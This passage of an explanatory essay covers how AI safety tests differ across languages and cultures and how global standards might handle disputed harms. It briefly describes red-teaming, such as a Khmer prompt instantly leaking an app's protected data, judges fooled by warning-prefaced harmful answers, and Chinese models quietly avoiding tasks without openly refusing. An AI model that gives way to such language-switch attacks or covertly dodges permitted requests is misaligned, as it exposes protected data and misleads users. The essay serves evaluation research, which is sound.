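The Chinese models also refused more when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. This pattern fits research on Chinese censorship, which has found that officials suppress calls for collective action more consistently than complaints. A general tendency to refuse criticism would not produce the pattern. American models showed weaker versions of both effects, so Chinese regulation can't be the only cause.

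When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the difference between requests about China and about a foreign country shrank from 62 points to about 20. This overstates how much more helpful the Chinese models became, because in 23 per cent of their answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English, they avoided the task without openly refusing, for instance by directing the user to official channels. Counting these answers as failures to help widened the difference again, though not to its size in English. Two AI reviewers classified the answers in Chinese, and Liu and colleagues treat those classifications as preliminary.

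Models that work with images show a similar shift. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), models refused slightly less often overall in Chinese than in English. But all nine, including those from outside China, described matters in the Chinese state's terms more often when prompted in Chinese, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Someone in Taipei who asks in Chinese about a protest may therefore get an answer with that framing.

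## What follows for global safety standards

Governments can agree on how to test a chatbot without agreeing on what it should refuse. Two countries could run the same prompts, find that a model wrote a poem mocking a saint in 30 of 100 attempts, and still disagree about whether that is too often, or whether the poem is harmful at all. By late 2026, governments had made real progress on test methods but had barely begun to agree on which results should count as a pass.

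### Nine participants and ten languages

Much of the joint testing takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego and made the UK their coordinator.

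*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a multilingual exercise in which every member except the United States took part. Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model out of its safeguards. On average, human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. On privacy, both models did better in at least one other language than in English.

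The participants also compared the human grades with those of a model judge. The two differed for 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. These errors are about as large as the gaps the exercise measured between languages, so comparing Japanese with English using the judge alone could mostly reflect bad grading. The judge's most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In Farsi it also missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. The Farsi grader suggested that speakers may find a blunt refusal impolite, and that models trained on their writing therefore give reasons before declining.

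Some difficulties came from law. One prompt was about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The grader of the Cantonese answers, who judged them by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that Eliot's works had been out of copyright in Canada since January 2016. British copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so it protects them until the end of 2035. Helping someone copy the poem could therefore be lawful in Vancouver and unlawful in London, regardless of local attitudes to plagiarism. A developer can't tell which law applies just because a user writes in Cantonese, since Cantonese speakers live in Hong Kong, mainland China, Malaysia, Canada and elsewhere.

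Most of the languages had few graders, and one person judged all the Farsi answers. The results are therefore better evidence of the problems of multilingual testing than of what Farsi speakers consider harmful.

### Singapore's move from stereotypes to leaks

Singapore's regulator IMDA gave each country more say over what counted as harm in its 2024 exercise on cultural bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), experts from each of the nine countries first chose the three kinds of bias that concerned them most.

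| Country | Top three concerns |
|---|---|
| China | Gender, national identity, geography |
| India | Gender, religion, caste |
| Indonesia | Religion, social class, geography |
| Japan | Gender, race or ethnicity, social class |
| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity, religion, social class |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, social class |
| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
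| Thailand | National identity, social class, geography |
| Vietnam | Gender, age, geography |

The experts then tried to get biased answers from four models in English and in a language of their region. Trained annotators decided which answers counted, using a guide whose threshold for harm was meant to match expectations in the country concerned. They accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 submitted answers, or about 60 per cent. Some of the others may have been rejected for breaking the contest rules, but the figure suggests that a local expert's view of what is harmful can still differ quite often from a locally adjusted threshold.

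About 69 per cent of the accepted answers came from prompts in regional languages. IMDA treats this as a sign of weaker safeguards but acknowledges that participants' skill in each language affected the result. In a follow-up round, 308 people from seven countries took part online, in languages including Tamil.

The next exercise, in January 2026, dropped stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make simulated apps reveal protected data. One participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the data in English, but got it from the same app immediately in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is a single case, and someone who had already beaten the app in English would have had a head start in Khmer. IMDA staff suggest in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026)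 that developers often tune chatbots too little for languages other than English.

The change of subject also made the results easier to compare. An app either reveals its secret or keeps it, and presumably nobody in the 14 countries thinks it should reveal it, so the 2026 exercise didn't need the separate threshold for each country that the 2024 one needed. But because everyone can score the 2026 exercise the same way, it can't show where people disagree about harm.

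### Two kinds of pass mark

The Network's first shared guidance, completed in July 2026, avoids such disagreements in a similar way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to define what they want to measure, use separate prompts for tuning and final scoring, and check a model judge against human graders. It deals mainly with capability tests, such as whether a model can answer graduate-level science questions. It does not cover refusal tests or the interpretation of results.

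That is probably why ten members could agree on it. A chemistry question has the same right answer in Nairobi and Tokyo, but a request for a poem about a saint may not. The guidance also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score. Disrespect and desecration are harder to score than chemistry, so evaluators may leave them out without anyone deciding that they don't matter.

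An appendix to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results hold in real use. A developer who tested a model only in English would presumably struggle to show this for users who write in Greek. Meeting the requirement would still not settle how many bad answers in Greek are too many. ISO/IEC Guide 51 also leaves the level of tolerable risk open.

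A pass mark can apply to a model or to a single answer. The mark for a model limits how many unacceptable answers it may give, and China's 95 per cent refusal target is one example. The Network's multilingual exercise had no such mark, so the average of 85.1 per cent was neither a pass nor a fail. The mark for an answer is the standard for judging it acceptable, and no one can calculate the percentage of acceptable answers without it.

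The joint exercise therefore needed a shared standard for answers, and not every grader agreed with it. Under the guidelines, instructions for making a fake video of a public figure to spread false news were acceptable because the answer included a warning. An answer about tracing other people's digital art was unacceptable because it had no warning, although it described no illegal steps. The Cantonese grader followed the guidelines in both cases but doubted them. Countries that adopt the same grading guide are therefore also agreeing on part of what counts as an acceptable answer, perhaps without debating it.

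### One poem under four designs

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a comic poem mocking a medieval saint. In some countries almost nobody would object, but in others many people pray to this saint and would see the poem as a serious wrong. A global standard could handle the request in at least four ways.

AILuminate comes closest to **one universal list**, because it uses the same definitions for every country. Like Anthropic's usage policy, it would probably allow the poem. A universal list could instead forbid the poem everywhere, but that would deprive people of satire that their own societies accept.

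This design makes models easy to compare and spreads the cost of writing prompts over many countries. Native speakers still have to check the translations and the grading in each new language. The design's main weakness is that it misses any harm its authors didn't recognise.

**A shared minimum with national additions.** A short list of harms would apply everywhere, and each country could add the poem to its own list. MLCommons leaves room for this by expecting some providers to be stricter than its benchmark. A standards body could also use the "global" and "local" labels in Peppin and colleagues' eight-language dataset, putting the global harms in the minimum and leaving the local ones to national lists.

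Results would remain comparable across countries for the shared minimum but not for each country's additions. Copyright suits this design because a national list can state when protection for Eliot's poems ends. The case of the saint is harder, because someone has to decide who may add religious insult to the list and what evidence they need. A rich country could also pay for thousands of local prompts while a poor one added none, leaving people in the poor country with less protection even if they cared just as much about these harms.

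Countries could follow a common procedure, with the same prompts and rating scale, while local panels rate the severity of each answer. IMDA's 2024 exercise worked roughly like this. If panels in three countries gave the poem average severities of 1.2, 2.4 and 4.3 out of 5, and a shared rule required controls for anything above 3, the chatbot would have to decline or change the poem only in the third country.

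If local panels decided what counts as harm, overall safety scores would lose much of their meaning. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 help with crimes and 150 mock saints. A panel that doesn't count mockery as harm would report a failure rate of 5 per cent, while one that does would report 20 per cent for the same answers. Publishing the number of each kind of answer alongside the local ratings would solve most of this problem, because readers could apply any country's ratings to the same counts.

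This design should miss fewer harms than a universal list, provided the prompts include local ones and the panels include the people most affected. But IMDA describes human testing and annotation as very resource-intensive, and is looking for ways to automate them. Using a model as the judge, however, would bring back the errors that the Network found in Japanese and Telugu.

**Adaptation to each user.** A chatbot could write the poem for someone who enjoys religious satire and offer a gentler one to someone who doesn't. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this approach. In the study, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). AI systems predicted the ratings significantly better when the researchers adapted the systems to individual people, although plenty of error remained.

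The raters' demographic and psychological traits were a much weaker guide, explaining only 2.3 per cent of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the model included combinations of traits. The first figure could not have been very high, because most of the variation was between prompts, not people. Even so, a chatbot would probably need to know a user's stated preferences, since it could infer little from their age, education or politics.

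A bigger problem is that the person who asks for the poem is seldom the person it offends. Adapting the answer to a user who enjoys mocking saints satisfies that user but does not protect believers who later see the poem online. The design works much better for harms to users themselves, such as distressing descriptions of violence, than for insults or threats to others. It would also require developers to keep information about users' religious and moral views, which is risky in a country that punishes some of those views.

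| Design | The poem | Comparability | Main expense | Harms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal list | Same rule everywhere | High | Checking translations and grading | Those the authors didn't recognise |
| Shared minimum with additions | Depends on national list | High for the minimum only | Writing local additions | Local harms in countries that can't pay |
| Common procedure, local severity | Depends on local panel | Good for counts, poor for overall scores | Local graders | Those the panel overlooks |
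| Adaptation to each user | Depends on the person asking | Low | Learning and protecting users' preferences | Harms to other people |

The designs can also work together. A universal list could cover help with murder, national additions could cover copyright terms, and local panels could rate religious insult. Users could choose how much violence they want in a story. This seems more sensible than using one design for everything, although people would still disagree about which design should handle which harms.

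### Who rates and who writes the tests

All four designs depend on human ratings at some point. Saakyan and colleagues want developers to recruit raters from every cultural quadrant. None of the eight datasets they analysed balanced its raters by both cultural background and the usual demographic groups. The traditional/self-expression and secular/survival quadrants had especially few raters. Adding raters from these two quadrants would reduce the risk of missing items like the roughly 10 per cent that Saakyan and colleagues flagged as culturally sensitive.

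The panels also need to be large enough to reflect the majority view in each quadrant reliably. If 60 per cent of people in a quadrant would object to an item, a majority of a random panel will object about 68 per cent of the time with five raters and about 85 per cent of the time with 25. With 25 raters in each of four quadrants, a set of 1,000 items needs 100,000 ratings. Using a trained model to pick the 460 items most likely to divide the quadrants, as in the earlier example, would reduce this to 46,000 ratings but miss about a fifth of the sensitive items.

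Better panels can't find harms that the test leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, notes in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) that translated benchmarks may miss harms that have no English equivalent. It recommends that native speakers write tests for their own culture from the start. From examples such as LinguaSafe, a 2025 multilingual benchmark, the Forum estimates that most such tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

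Safety tests are slow to cover more languages. MLCommons' AILuminate works in English, French and Chinese, and there are plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Pluralis, which local teams wrote, is a better model for finding unfamiliar harms, but its prompts come from only six places. In February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which include developing tests for neglected languages and cultures. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* points out that the commitments are voluntary, and that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark.

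Since nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, the Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers. Developers would test some languages in full, give others basic coverage, and guarantee a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. This is a reasonable way to ration money, but it could preserve the present inequality if being in the lowest tier means that nobody collects the data a language needs to move up.

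### Self-determination and human rights

One argument for local standards is that people should decide what counts as harm in their own society. Chuor (2026), in *Local languages and cultural data are essential for inclusive AI*, argues that Cambodia and its neighbours must build datasets that reflect their own languages and cultures to avoid marginalisation. The argument is partly about competence, since leading models are still weak in Khmer. It also has some force as an argument about power, because few Cambodians will have had a say if engineers in California decide how a Cambodian chatbot should treat monks or the monarchy.

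A country's additions to a global safety standard should rest on evidence from ordinary residents who can answer privately, because self-determination belongs to people and a government may speak for them without asking. A ministry could, for example, add criticism of itself to the national list of harms and call that culture. Asking residents works in countries where people can speak freely. Elsewhere, their answers may only repeat the official position, and a foreign developer has no good way to find out what they think.

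Accurate evidence about a country's majority can still leave out a minority. If 5 per cent of the population belongs to a persecuted religion, a random panel of 25 has about a 28 per cent chance of including none of them, and a majority vote would ignore them even if one or two took part. Experts' rankings can also leave out minorities. In IMDA's 2024 exercise, none of the nine countries' experts put sexual orientation or disability among their top three concerns. They may have considered both important but ranked other concerns higher. Even so, a standard that covered only the top three would protect neither group. Developers could reduce this problem by deliberately recruiting members of vulnerable minorities and reporting their ratings separately.

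Human rights can limit what majorities and governments may decide. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* calls for writing human rights into technical specifications. It also calls for companies, governments and standards bodies to check for human rights risks, and for more kinds of people to take part in the standards bodies. On this view, a country may set its own rules about the saint, but no local vote can make it acceptable for a chatbot to encourage violence against gay people.

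Critics can answer that rights are themselves a cultural product. Shweder, for example, would link them to the secular West's ethics of autonomy. More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is some evidence of wider support. But that evidence is limited, because governments, not their citizens, joined the treaty, some with reservations, and China signed it but never ratified it. A better reply is that dissidents and minorities in many non-Western countries appeal to these rights against their own governments, so a Ugandan who wants protection from a mob, for example, is not imposing a foreign value on Uganda.

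Rights also don't settle every case. The same covenant protects freedom of expression and requires countries to prohibit religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A mild joke about a saint is clearly allowed under these rules, and a call to burn down the saint's church is not. A cruel poem posted during a religious riot could count as protected expression or as incitement, so someone who knows the place would still have to judge it.

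A minimum based on rights has to limit refusals as well as harmful answers. If countries may only add prohibitions to the minimum, they can't permit threats against a minority, but they can forbid chatbots to discuss the minority's existence. A government could then silence people while complying with the standard. To prevent this, the minimum would need a second set of prompts that every model must answer, such as how to organise a lawful petition or where a gay teenager can find support. China's security requirements already limit needless refusals, so the idea is practical, though governments would disagree about which prompts belong in the set.

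### Location and stereotypes

Developers who adapt answers by country risk stereotyping users. Country predicted the offensiveness ratings in D3 poorly, so a chatbot that assumed every user in Cairo was devout would often be wrong. It might also refuse to write a poem for an Egyptian atheist that it would write for a devout Canadian.

When a chatbot knows only a user's location, it has to make some assumptions about them. Location is good evidence of which copyright law applies and whether the user may carry an e-cigarette, but poor evidence of their sense of humour or religion. A developer could therefore use location to warn people about the law, and ask them about their preferences or let them change the settings. A wrong guess about a user's taste is easy to correct when nobody else is at risk.

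Location is least useful when the law itself endangers people. A chatbot that follows local law might have to withhold information from people the law persecutes, and a developer that breaks the law might lose access to the country, leaving everyone there without the service. Human rights advocates can reasonably object to withholding the information, and local users to losing the service.

### One standard for catastrophic risks

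The case for a single global standard is strongest for catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. An epidemic caused by such a weapon could spread to countries whose people had no say in the standard. Attackers can also pretend to be in another country or write in another language, so a lenient rule in one place would weaken protection everywhere.

Average refusal rates across languages are misleading. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with weapons in nine languages and only 50 per cent in a tenth. Its average is 94 per cent, but an attacker with a translation tool can use the tenth language. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends reporting results for each language and testing for jailbreaks in more languages than ordinary use would justify.

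Even here, the danger can depend on local conditions. The Forum gives the example of a country without good controls on access to biological materials, where an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker meaningful help. A model may also add much more to an attacker's abilities in a language where a web search turns up very little. The Forum therefore wants testers to compare a model with the sources available in each language.

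These differences are reasons to measure danger locally, but they don't justify allowing more dangerous answers in places with better controls, because an answer written in one country can reach another within seconds. A single standard would have to judge an answer by how severe the harm would be in the most vulnerable place it could plausibly reach. This might block some legitimate research in countries with strong controls, but developers could limit this problem by giving vetted scientists separate access.

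The procedure from the 2024 Singapore exercise would be hard to apply to weapons. Local experts could discuss stereotypes openly, but prompts about pathogens may contain dangerous details, and each translator or annotation service that handles them could leak them. Export controls can also restrict who may see them. Few people have both the necessary scientific knowledge and fluency in a low-resource language. The Forum thinks national AI safety institutes are well placed to bring such people together and provide secure facilities, but the Network has only ten members, and Kenya is the only one in Africa.

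Countries that agree mass death is bad may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. They could all want to prevent an engineered epidemic but differ on how small the chance must be, or how much useful biology they would give up to reduce it further. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's members plan to work next on shared methods for common problems in evaluation, especially for AI agents.
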